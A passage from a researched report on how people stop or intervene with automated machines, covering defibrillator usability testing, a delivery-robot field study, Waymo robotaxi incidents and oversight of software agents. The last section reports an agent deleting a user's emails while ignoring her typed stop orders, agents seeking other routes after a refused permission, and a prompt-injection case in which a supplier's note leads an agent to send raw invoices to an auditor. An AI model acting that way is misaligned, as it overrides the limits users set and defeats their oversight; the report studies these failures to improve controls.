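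A Dutch study, which NEJM Clinician summarized in 2011, covered 2,833 patients of all ages. Lay rescuers used an on-site AED on 128 of them (4.5 per cent), emergency services sent an AED to another 478, and the remaining 2,227 had none. Half of the patients treated with an on-site AED survived without serious brain damage, compared with 17 per cent of those who waited for emergency services to bring one, after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

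Many arrests happen at home, with no public AED nearby, and many patients have a rhythm that a shock cannot treat, so these percentages do not measure reluctance. But some of the gap is due to a lack of knowledge that voice prompts cannot fix, because they start only when someone opens the machine. Mostafavi's *Are schools and communities prepared for cardiac emergencies in teens?* describes a recent US poll in which only about half of parents were aware of an AED at their teenager's school, and even fewer knew where it was.

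### How regulators test for lay use

In September 2004, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the Philips HeartStart Home as the first AED for sale without a prescription. According to ScienceBlog, Philips had to show that lay people could use it safely and effectively with only the device and its written instructions.

The company's evidence came from two kinds of test. In simulated use, a person tries to rescue a manikin while observers record what goes wrong. In a label comprehension test, a person reads the instructions and answers questions about them. The comprehension test is necessary because someone may complete a simulated rescue perfectly without knowing when not to use the machine.

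Innolitics reports that 87 per cent of 61 people who relied only on the defibrillator's voice and pictures succeeded, as did 89 per cent of 63 people who first watched a short training video. Another 353 people each read one of four pieces of labelling and took a multiple-choice test, and Philips found that they understood all four well. Some of them then attempted a rescue. The success rate was 97 per cent among those who had read the quick reference guide and 83 per cent among those who had read the owner's manual.

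People who had read the manual did no better than the people in the other test who had read nothing. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but the result gives robot makers little reason to expect that an emergency procedure deep in a manual will help.

The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) contains the general rules for such tests. The August 2026 version is the first revision in ten years. It mostly updates definitions and paperwork and leaves the core expectations for testing unchanged, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

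Under the 2016 text, a company should test at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, counting lay people and professionals as separate groups. If real users will have no training, the participants should have none either. The company's employees should almost never take part. For an AED sold over the counter, each participant gets one attempt, because a second attempt would be irrelevant in an actual emergency.

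The FDA also asks observers to record close calls, in which a person makes a mistake and recovers, and to interview participants afterwards about every error. If people fail at a critical step and the company responds with a better label or more training, it has to test the change and show that it works. Several machines in earlier sections would have had trouble meeting that requirement, including the Lexus whose start button worked differently while the car was moving.

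### What 15 people can reveal

Suppose a design fault trips a fraction *p* of all users, and *n* people try the machine independently. The chance that none of them meets the fault is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

chance of seeing the fault at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A test with 15 people has a 96.5 per cent chance of revealing a fault that affects 20 per cent of users, because the chance that none of the 15 encounters it is 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5 per cent. For a fault that affects 5 per cent of users, the chance of revealing it falls to 53.7 per cent.

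| Share of users the fault trips | Chance that 15 people reveal it | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.5% | 14 |
| 5% | 53.7% | 59 |
| 1% | 14.0% | 299 |

None of the 15 schoolchildren misplaced a pad, but by the same formula the true failure rate could still be as high as 18 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Chance could also help explain the difference between the two Philips results. All 14 people in the valid trials of the OnSite gave a shock, while about eight of the 61 untrained people who tried the closely related Home model did not succeed. If the true failure rate was 13 per cent for both models, 14 successes in a row would still happen about one time in seven.

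The FDA acknowledges that none of the formula's assumptions is realistic. One is that everyone has the same chance of encountering a fault. If a tenth of the public has poor hearing and half of them cannot follow a quiet voice prompt, the fault affects 5 per cent of users overall. A test will miss it if nobody with poor hearing takes part, and a random group of 15 will include no such person about 21 per cent of the time. Recruiting a few people with poor hearing would do more to reveal the fault than adding another 15 people at random.

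The FDA supports its minimum with a 2003 study by Faulkner in which 60 people used a piece of software. Random groups of 15 found 97 per cent of the known problems on average, and never less than 90 per cent. Groups of five averaged 86 per cent, but the worst group found only 55 per cent. However, Faulkner counted a problem as known only if at least one of the 60 people had run into it. A fault that affects one user in a hundred has a 55 per cent chance of affecting none of the 60, in which case these percentages would not count it as missed.

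The FDA intends the test to show which part of a design confuses people and why, not to measure how often they fail. Fifteen people are enough to find the worst faults cheaply, but too few to support a statement such as "99 per cent of bystanders can stop this robot".

### Why a robot is harder than a defibrillator

An AED has one task, and the steps always come in the same order, so its designers can write the whole script in advance. A single script would not be enough for a malfunctioning robot, which may require different actions in different places.

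An AED also gives its user more time than a moving robot does. Its voice prompt can repeat until the pads are on, and although every minute lowers the patient's chances, fumbling for ten seconds is usually not fatal. A robot rolling towards a child doesn't leave time for even one spoken sentence. Untrained people can complete a rescue with an AED in 90 seconds, which would have been too long in the case of the dancing robot in Cupertino.

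The AED checks the patient before it allows a shock, so an untrained user can do little damage. A robot would need an equally reliable way to tell a sensible stop from a dangerous one. The AED also has the great advantage that it is still working when people need it. A robot that coaches people through its own breakdown needs a voice and a stop circuit that keep working when the rest of it fails.

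Some of the design lessons still apply to robots. On the Avive, pulling the red tab both uncovers the pads and turns the machine on, so the person cannot forget to turn it on. A single pull could likewise stop a robot, with no app to open first.

The test transfers best to other machines, because it doesn't depend on what the machine is for. A robot maker could stage a fault in its robot and give 15 people who have never seen the machine one attempt each to stop it. Such a test would almost certainly have revealed the trouble people had with the off button on the pleading robot.

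## Observation of robots and driverless taxis in public

Observers in public places can see whether people who come across a stuck robot step in at all. A staged test cannot measure this, because volunteers know that somebody expects them to act. Passersby have no instructions, no duty to the robot's owner and something else to do.

### A stuck robot in Sydney

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, put a delivery robot on a university campus in Sydney for a total of 15.5 hours over nine days at three sites. The robot was a white box about the size of a large suitcase, with a sign that read "on delivery". In this Wizard-of-Oz study, a researcher drove the robot up to a puddle full of leaves and stopped it, as if its software could not tell whether the way was clear. Two lenses like binoculars then flipped open. Anyone who bent down and looked through them saw a picture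 of the puddle, a description of the problem and a request for help, and could answer by speaking.

The researchers deliberately hid the request because most participants in their earlier virtual-reality experiment had found a robot's spoken requests rude. They relied on people's curiosity instead.

Few people were curious enough to stop and help. About 13,000 people walked past in those hours, judging by the researchers' counts of foot traffic, but individuals or groups stopped to help only 29 times. The estimate is rough because the researchers counted for 15 minutes per site and the robot was not stuck the whole time. After a slow start, they added a flag on a pole, which waved, turned as if searching and nodded at people, and later a two-note beep.

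| Site | Signals | Hours | Times people helped | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement at the edge of campus | Peephole | 3.5 | 8 | 2.3 |
| Same pavement | Peephole and flag | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Main path from public transport | Peephole and flag | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Same path | Peephole, flag and beep | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Courtyard | Peephole and flag | 3.5 | 5 | 1.4 |

The flag made no visible difference. The beep made more people look, including some who had been staring at their phones, but it did not clearly lead more people to help. With so few cases, only a very large effect would have been noticeable.

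The researchers also interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot and moved on. Nine had not realized that it needed help, including two who thought the flag was a greeting and three who thought the beep was a warning to keep clear. Three others were in a hurry. The remaining nine understood that the robot needed help but left it, five of them because it belonged to someone else. One "thought it would just be rude to touch it". Three felt unqualified and assumed that a professional would come.

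The laboratory experiments on stepping in provided little evidence about whether people doubt they are allowed to do so. In Sydney, such doubts were among the most common reasons for walking on, at least among people who had understood the problem. Some passers-by looked around for the person in charge.

Those who helped found it easy. In 27 of the 29 cases they looked through the lenses first, and in the other two they worked out the problem from the puddle. Most just told the robot to keep going, but four cleared the leaves away and two pushed it. Other people's presence sometimes encouraged them to help, contrary to the bystander effect. One group was about to leave when a second group arrived, and the two groups talked it over and approached the robot together.

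Ten of the 24 helpers the researchers interviewed said they trusted the robot more after the encounter, and only one trusted it less. But a robot stuck at a puddle can wait for the one passer-by in several hundred who is curious, and bad advice would probably have done little more than get its wheels wet. If it had been rolling towards a child, someone would have had to act within seconds, probably without bending down to read a screen. The danger would also have been much easier to notice, so the low rate of help in Sydney does not predict how many people would step in to prevent an injury.

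### Strangers as unpaid helpers

Passers-by have also helped commercial robots without being asked. Yu and colleagues review field studies in which pedestrians cleared obstacles from a robot's path, pushed delivery robots through heavy snow, or paused their work to let one pass. In an older art project, a small robot called Tweenbot, which had no sensors and could not navigate, reached its destination because strangers kept turning it the right way. A light robot on wheels is easy to help because anyone can see that it can be pushed and which way it was heading.

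Anna Dobrosovestnova and Tim Reinboth, who studied such encounters, object that helping a robot is invisible labour. A company that sends a robot out in snow saves the cost of a worker each time a stranger frees it, and the stranger gets nothing. They also acknowledge that people may help out of affection and enjoy it, as the Sydney helpers did. One of them was thinking of the customer, whose delivery was "going to be late".

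The objection applies most strongly to a business that depends on free help, or that designs its robots to look pitiful to get it, and less to a robot that merely allows help. Marron and colleagues' principle of passive acceptance requires only that a robot allow help, and a company can follow it and still send its own staff promptly.

The burden is easier to see for police and firefighters, because helping autonomous machines takes them away from other work. An article from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, argues that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" automated vehicles. Driverless taxis create most of this extra work, and at about two tonnes they are too heavy to free with a gentle push.

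### The death of KitKat

Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi stopped on 16th Street in San Francisco to pick up passengers. KitKat, a cat who lived in a shop on the street, walked under the front of the car. Meg Brigman, who had petted him at a bar twenty minutes earlier, ran over, crouched by the front right wheel and tried to lure him out.

The shop's security camera recorded what followed. According to Mission Local (2025), KitKat was under the car for about 25 seconds. Brigman backed away a couple of feet, and within seconds the car drove off. A rear tyre ran over KitKat as he moved back towards the pavement, and he died at a veterinary clinic.

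In The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025), Brigman recalls that she could not decide between hitting a camera and screaming, and "sort of froze". She had noticed the danger, understood it and wanted to act, but she got stuck at the third of the six steps to a successful intervention, which is finding an action available to her.

Waymo provided one official action for people outside the car, which was to scan a QR code on its body that led to a web page with contact information. Even if Brigman had known about the code, she would have had less than 25 seconds to take out her phone, scan the code, reach a person and explain about the cat. In Austin, a trained police officer took about 30 seconds to get into another Waymo after scanning its code.

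She could have asked the taxi's waiting passengers to get in and press the help button on the screen, but she would also have had to wait for a stranger to answer. Hitting a camera or screaming might have worked, though nothing on the car suggested that either would.

Of Brigman's options, staying where she was had the best chance of working. Waymo's spokeswoman said the car pulled away once the pedestrian had moved out of its path, so Brigman may have been keeping it in place without knowing it until she stepped back. She later wondered whether she should have stood in front of it, but her partner told her that would have been far too risky. A stranger has no way to test whether a particular car will stay put, and someone who stands in front of a car with an inattentive human driver could die.

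Brigman could not have known any of this by looking at the car. Its flashing lights showed that it was waiting for passengers but not how long it would wait. A few seconds' warning before it moved, like the one in the third design of the hypothetical delivery robot, might have given her time to shout or step back in front of it.

People disagree about whether a human driver would have spared the cat. Waymo's defenders point out that human drivers kill hundreds of animals in San Francisco every year, and that a driver behind closed windows at midnight might also have ignored a stranger. Brigman believes a driver would have seen her kneeling there and asked what was wrong. With a human driver, she could at least have knocked on the window, which everybody knows how to do. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies driverless cars, told The New York Times that Waymo's software can interpret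 a police officer's hand signals but probably couldn't recognize a crouching person as a sign of possible trouble.

Waymo first said that the cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away", and did not mention Brigman. According to Mission Local, the video contradicts this. The company later said it had left her out to avoid suggesting that she was to blame. Without the shop's camera, witnesses' memories would have been the only public evidence that someone had tried to intervene.

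Brigman, who supports Waymo, wants the company to put sensors under its cars and give people outside a way to communicate with them. The sensors could detect another cat under a car, and communication could also help with hazards engineers haven't anticipated.

### A car on a passenger's foot

About two weeks later, another Waymo did stop, but then nobody could get it to move. NHTSA's *Report 30270-13161* (2025) gives the company's account. Just after midnight one November night, two passengers in Scottsdale, Arizona, took off their seat belts and opened a rear door while the car was moving. The car detected the open door and began to slow. One passenger put his feet on the ground before it had stopped, and the rear tyre came to rest on his right foot. The car stayed there until emergency services arrived and lifted it.

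Accounts differ on why a teenage passenger got out of a Waymo robotaxi. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* cites a police report in which an officer overheard him saying that the car had told him to get out in the middle of the street. A Waymo spokesperson said he had opened the door while the car was going 35 miles per hour. Both could be true if he misheard or misunderstood a message, but neither account establishes that he did.

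A passer-by heard the passenger screaming and called for help, which was probably all a passer-by could do. If the car had had a driver, someone would have shouted to roll forward a few inches. That might have freed the foot at once or injured it further, and a remote employee who could not see the tyre would have had good reason to leave the car where it was. The car was right to stop when the door opened, but a second later the passenger needed it to move. A stop button would have been useless to him because the car had already stopped. None of the reports says how long his foot was under the wheel.

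### What people inside can do

A Waymo passenger can reach a human by tapping a button on the car's screen or in the phone app. Hoodline (2026) reports that a collision automatically alerts the company's support team, and that Waymo advises riders to stay in the car with their seat belts on and to call 911 if they feel threatened.

This advice is reasonable when the danger is outside and the car can drive on, but poor when the car itself is in the wrong place. In January 2026, a Waymo stopped on light-rail tracks in Phoenix. The passenger had to judge, without training, that the general rule should be ignored, and fled.

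Waymo's remote assistants advise the cars but do not steer them, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). When the driving software cannot resolve a situation, it sends them a request, and they reply with guidance, such as how to get through a construction zone. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Half work in Arizona or Michigan and half in the Philippines. A more experienced team in the United States deals with the police, collisions and towing.

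The arrangement works best when the software detects that it needs help. In KitKat's case it detected no such need, so assistants had no reason to check on the car. Passengers can press a button to start a conversation, but people on the pavement have only the QR code.

### What police and firefighters can do

First responders can also use hand signals, call the company on a dedicated telephone line, or take the wheel. Two scenes from the same night in Austin show how much the results can vary.

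Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 near a bar on West Sixth Street. About eight minutes after the first emergency call, a Waymo trying to make a U-turn stopped sideways across a street and blocked an ambulance. In a bystander's video, a woman shouts at the car to go. A man answers, "we just need to get into it, I think", which was the right idea, but no stranger could have carried it out.

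A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned the QR code, as Waymo's guide for emergency responders recommends. He got in about 30 seconds later, then needed nearly a minute, while talking to Waymo's staff, to disengage the automation and drive the car into a parking garage. The ambulance had already taken another route, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that officials did not think the encounter significantly hindered the response.

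A few minutes later and a couple of streets away, firefighters found four or five Waymos blocking a corridor they had set up for ambulances. The Austin Chronicle quotes a battalion chief telling city councillors that firefighters and police tried to wave the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after responders had contacted remote assistance.

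An officer directing traffic naturally waves, which a human driver would understand at once. When a driverless car ignores the wave, the hand signal becomes a false affordance, and the officer may lose several minutes before trying something else. A police lieutenant told the councillors that automated vehicles in the city had had difficulty following human traffic control since July 2023, and that they obeyed traffic lights more reliably than they obeyed officers.

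Trefz, Ivie and colleagues (2025), in *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, gathered responders, companies and regulators at a meeting in Texas and reviewed the companies' written plans for dealing with emergency services. Responders asked for markings that identify a car as automated, a contact number on the vehicle, a light that shows whether the automation is on, and a manual override. They also reported long waits for remote operators. Every company has its own vehicles and procedures, so a firefighter who has learned one company's may not know how to handle another's. Some roadside assistance workers had received no training from the companies.

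### When everybody needs help at once

Waymo's telephone line for first responders failed during a blackout in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of the city, and more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark traffic lights or in traffic lanes. Their software treats a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before the car proceeds. In KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's head of emergency management describes 31 calls to the line. One dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

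If 1,500 cars each sent one request at the same moment and each response took a minute, 70 assistants would need about 21 minutes to respond to them all, even if no other car in the country needed help. A car may also send another request at the next dark junction. One assistant for every 43 cars may be enough when cars get into difficulty one at a time, but a blackout affects all of them at once.

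Workers had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand, and first responders moved two of them. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymos delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and got in firefighters' way at two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo said its cars crossed 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out that evening without incident. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault.

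Waymo apologized at a hearing in March 2026. It had updated how its cars handle dead traffic lights, changed its procedures for power cuts and improved its staffing for large incidents. A city supervisor asked how first responders would be free to help people in a crisis. According to Futurism, a Waymo manager replied that the company had helped train 1,000 of them online, which did not satisfy the supervisor. Training makes the responders' own part of the job quicker, but the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold had called the right number and needed someone to answer.

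### The regulator's letter

On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, wrote to every developer of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders over the previous several months (NHTSA, 2026). Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison rejected the defence that these were rare "edge cases" and announced that the companies were to present solutions at meetings by the end of the month.

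The letter does not list the incidents, but local officials and reporters had documented several. In October 2025, a Waymo entered a fire scene in Austin, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water. Newser's *A Waymo Passenger Took Quite the Detour in LA* (2025) reports that at about 3:40 one morning in late November, a Waymo carrying a passenger drove into the middle of a police stop in Los Angeles. The police told ABC News that they had not yet closed the street and that the car had not affected their tactics (ABC Audio, 2025). The passenger had not chosen to be there and may have had no quick way to turn the car round.

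*Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*, an Axios article, reports that Waymo declined to comment on the letter. After the Los Angeles incident, Waymo had said that it learns from unusual events. After the Austin shooting, it said that it had given officials a confidential account, including planned improvements. Axios also noted that NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation into the pattern, though it often does so for similar concerns.

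In late November 2026 Waymo recalled its whole fleet twice on the same day. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, one press report said Waymo had already sent out an update for the problem with emergency commands. A few days before the recalls, California's motor vehicle department had decided to bar the company's robotaxis from the state's freeways.

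If the update works, the car will again respond to an officer's raised hand as the officer expects. That would be better than any new control because officers would have nothing to learn. It would help people like Brigman less, because the software has to respond to gestures from someone with no uniform or standard signals, and distinguish them from those of a pedestrian waving to a friend.

### Stopping a car to cause trouble

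Members of the public already have ways to stop a driverless taxi, and some have used them against the companies or the passengers. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco found that a traffic cone on the bonnet of a Waymo or a Cruise, a rival taxi that General Motors has since withdrawn, stopped the car until somebody removed the cone. They spread the method in online videos to protest against the expansion of driverless taxis, and Waymo called it vandalism.

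A traffic cone placed on the hood of a driverless taxi works as an emergency stop, though no designer intended it. People can use it without a phone, training or permission. Because it works by confusing the sensors, the companies can't easily prevent it without making the cars less cautious. Its faults as a safety control are that the person needs a cone and the car must already be stopped or moving very slowly.

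An easier method is to stand in front of the car. In September 2024, two men in San Francisco did this to a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number. A human driver might have reversed or edged forward, but the Waymo would not drive at the men, and its passenger could not make it go around them. This caution let the men trap her, though it might have saved KitKat if Brigman had stayed put.

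Some people vandalize driverless cars as well as block them. WHYY's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* reports that demonstrators in Los Angeles vandalized Waymos in 2025, apparently because they feared that police could use the cars' video. A company that puts a stop button on the outside of its cars has to expect such people to press it.

### The argument over public control

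Companies have good reasons to limit what strangers can do. Industry representatives told Trefz and colleagues that even conspicuous markings could lead other drivers to behave strangely around automated vehicles. A public stop button would be riskier, because a prankster could use it to strand a taxi and its passenger in traffic. Waymo can also cite its safety record. It reports that its rate of crashes with serious injuries in San Francisco is 88 per cent below that of human drivers.

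The public can already stop a driverless car by standing in the road, but this is a poor stop control. Harassers and pranksters use it freely. It fails people who want to prevent harm, because they don't know whether the car will stay put and have to risk injury to find out. A stop button would add little to what harassers can already do, but it would give Brigman something to press. The crash record doesn't settle whether the public needs a button either, because it compares how often cars and human drivers crash, not how often a person on the pavement can see a danger that the car fails to detect.

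This reply is weaker for a moving car. Nobody can safely stop a taxi at 30 miles per hour by standing in front of it, so a control that worked at that speed, such as a radio signal or a shouted command, would give harassers a new power. Using it on a fast road would also be dangerous.

A control that works only when the car is already stopped would avoid most of these problems. A button near each wheel could hold the car for 30 seconds, tell the person it was doing so, and connect them to remote staff, who could see through the cameras and extend or end the hold. In the earlier calculation of what a public stop is worth, a needless press would then count as a half-minute delay. Staff could not have answered during the blackout, so the hold would also need a safe way to end without them. No operator appears to have tested such a button, and it would have to pass the same kind of trial as a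 defibrillator.

Police and firefighters are a simpler case because there are fewer of them and a company can check who they are. The Austin officer would have taken less than two minutes if he had not had to go through a remote specialist. But thieves will also want a key that lets every officer drive every taxi, so companies have a reason to keep a person involved.

### What nobody outside the companies can count

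The known incidents, like accident files, cannot show how often people fail, because people film a taxi that blocks an ambulance but not one that pulls over when a firefighter waves. If Brigman had coaxed the cat out, there would have been nothing to post. Official tallies do not fill this gap. Austin has logged 248 incidents with automated vehicles since 2023, including collisions and near misses, but the list depends on what people choose to submit, and nobody independently verifies the reports.

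The Sydney study is an exception because the researchers watched everyone who passed, including those who did nothing. They could do this because they had staged the problem and knew when to look.

Driverless taxi companies hold figures that they have not made public. The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) reports that Cruise would not disclose how long its cars' unexpected stops lasted. The city's own records show stops lasting from minutes to hours. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told state officials only that its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". At a March hearing, Waymo declined to tell the city how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

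In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistance. In a letter urging NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) complained that they refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. The companies may fear that competitors or critics would misuse the numbers, and a high figure could simply mean that a company's cars request help when they should. But without the numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether an assistant usually answers in five seconds or five minutes.

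Waymo could answer much of the question about bystanders without an experiment by publishing how many people outside its cars scan the QR code, how long they wait to reach a person, and how often the car has driven away by then.

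## Records of how people approve and interrupt software agents

A software agent can send mail, buy things or change files on a person's behalf. Users can't physically restrain it, so they have to rely on the controls on the screen unless they can get to the computer it runs on. Every approval and interruption passes through the developer's software, so developers can count much of what driverless taxi companies don't disclose. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic published some of its figures.

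### Plans, permission requests, stops and undo

Some agents display a plan before they start. In Magentic-UI, a research system, the user can edit the plan, take over the browser during the task, and approve or refuse consequential actions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on volunteers in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). A newcomer can usually follow a plan, and can read it before the agent has done anything. But a list of steps doesn't show what must stay unchanged. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), Yang, Pu and colleagues give the example of postponing a briefing by a day, where the agent must change the calendar entry and the team announcement but leave a settled flight booking alone.

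Agents may also ask permission before an action. That action waits for the answer, but the agent's earlier actions are not undone. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products ask "Allow this action?" with no context, and most show a raw command on a single line, which means little to a newcomer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents look for another route after a refusal, so a person who refuses may block only one way of doing something they wanted to stop entirely.

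A stop button is easy to recognize, but its label doesn't show how much it stops. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers and direct through chat apps. Its stop command ends the current run, clears queued messages and halts any helper agents. To stop programs running in the background, the user has to ask the agent to run a separate command, according to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*.

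Users can type an order to stop without needing a button, but an empty text box doesn't show which words will work. Spoken commands have the same problem. OpenClaw treats most messages sent during a run as guidance for the agent's next decision, so a command already under way may finish before the agent considers the message.

None of these ways of stopping an agent reverses what it has already done. That requires undo, but *Can You Undo It?* (2026) argues that having an undo command does not justify letting an agent act alone. Restoring a file requires a copy of its earlier state, permission to restore it, a tested method and protection for any work done since, and undo cannot make someone forget an email they have read. Yang and colleagues' prototype therefore marks each action as reversible, irreversible or "compensatable", meaning that a further action can make up for it, such as issuing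 a correction after a wrong announcement.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked the software agent OpenClaw to check her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to". According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which compresses a long session to fit the amount of text a language model can take in. Compaction removed her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails.

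Yue was following the agent on her phone, and at 6:00 she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She finally ran, "like I was defusing a bomb", to the Mac mini that hosted it.

A change to OpenClaw's code soon afterwards, *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, shows why her orders probably failed. Until then the software accepted only "/stop" and six plain words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt), and the word had to be the whole message. "Stop" by itself would have ended the run, but adding the agent's name, as people do when they are desperate to be heard, kept the software from recognising the order.

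Within days, a new release recognized all three of her orders, as well as stop words in several other languages, according to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The developers' first version of the change had left out "do not do that". The longer list is an improvement, but it still requires an exact match, so "leave my mail alone" would not stop a run.

The instruction to wait for approval and the typed order to stop both failed. Physical access to the computer worked, but only after the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). The instruction existed only as text in the agent's working memory and was lost when that memory was compacted. A permission rule enforced by separate software would have survived. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public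 reports of agents misusing their access to files and found 28 in which an instruction was lost from memory in this way. They note that even a better model cannot follow an instruction it no longer has.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her*. But she was better prepared than most rookies. She told commenters on X that she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She also noticed the problem within minutes, saw that her orders weren't working and knew which machine to run to. Someone whose agent runs in a distant data centre couldn't reach the machine to stop it.

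### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Anthropic's Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs programs. For most of its history, it asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

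A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9 per cent, barely less than the 100 per cent approved by a user who never reads them. To find out whether people consider what they approve, somebody has to plant requests they should refuse.

Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers who thought they were in a general coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

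The testers were not risking their own files, so they were probably less careful than people working on their own projects. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but it may also occur because people who click without reading are more likely to reach their fiftieth request. Asking for approval less often would probably help, but not enough, since the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

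Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users who reject a plan may simply prefer another approach, but they can hardly know that without reading the plan.

Some developers have reduced the number of permission requests by running the agent in a sandbox, which limits what it can reach. Anthropic reports that this cut requests by 84 per cent. Another approach is to offer narrower permissions. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people, 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. When the interface suggested limits, such as sending email only to one company's addresses, participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often, and 15 of the 16 preferred it.

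Anthropic's main answer is to take the decision away from the user. In auto mode, a second AI model checks each risky action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 89 per cent of the commands planted in the experiment, and in August 2026 it became the default for individual and team subscribers. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when agents run for longer, but the gap between 89 and 13.6 per cent is too wide for this commercial interest to explain. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, the checker let 17 per cent through, and Anthropic warned against using it in place of careful human review where the stakes were high.

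Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. This is another example of Bainbridge's irony, in which the person gets the hardest cases after a long time without practice.

### Who interrupts, and why

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all of the agent's actions automatically in about 20 per cent of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds long.

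Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking every action in advance and instead watch for trouble. This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Users who approve each action by hand can refuse it at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and people who disliked the agent may have quit before reaching 750 sessions. Both rates are also averages across users with similar experience, so the users who approve all actions automatically may not be the ones who interrupt.

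People mostly interrupt agents for routine reasons. Claude, Anthropic's own model, sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent, the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 20 people each did 20 tasks with a browser agent. Another reason for stepping in was that some people realized what they wanted only when they saw the agent doing something else, such as choosing the wrong brand of toothpaste. Some people hardly ever stepped in, while others did so late and finished the task themselves.

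A count of interruptions can't show how much harm people prevented. An interruption that saved a database counts the same as one from a bored user, and nobody knows what the agent would have done if it hadn't been stopped. Developers could estimate what it would have done by letting a copy of the agent continue in an isolated copy of the files.

Interrupting also comes too late for some actions. Anthropic judged 0.8 per cent of nearly a million agent actions, or about 8,000, to be irreversible. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of damaged or leaked files, and 40 per cent of those with a known outcome described harm that could not be repaired.

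### Experiments with better displays

Since the records cannot show whether a different prompt would lead to better decisions, researchers have tested some. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless unless the user knows what came before. In their example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file and then ask to send it to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

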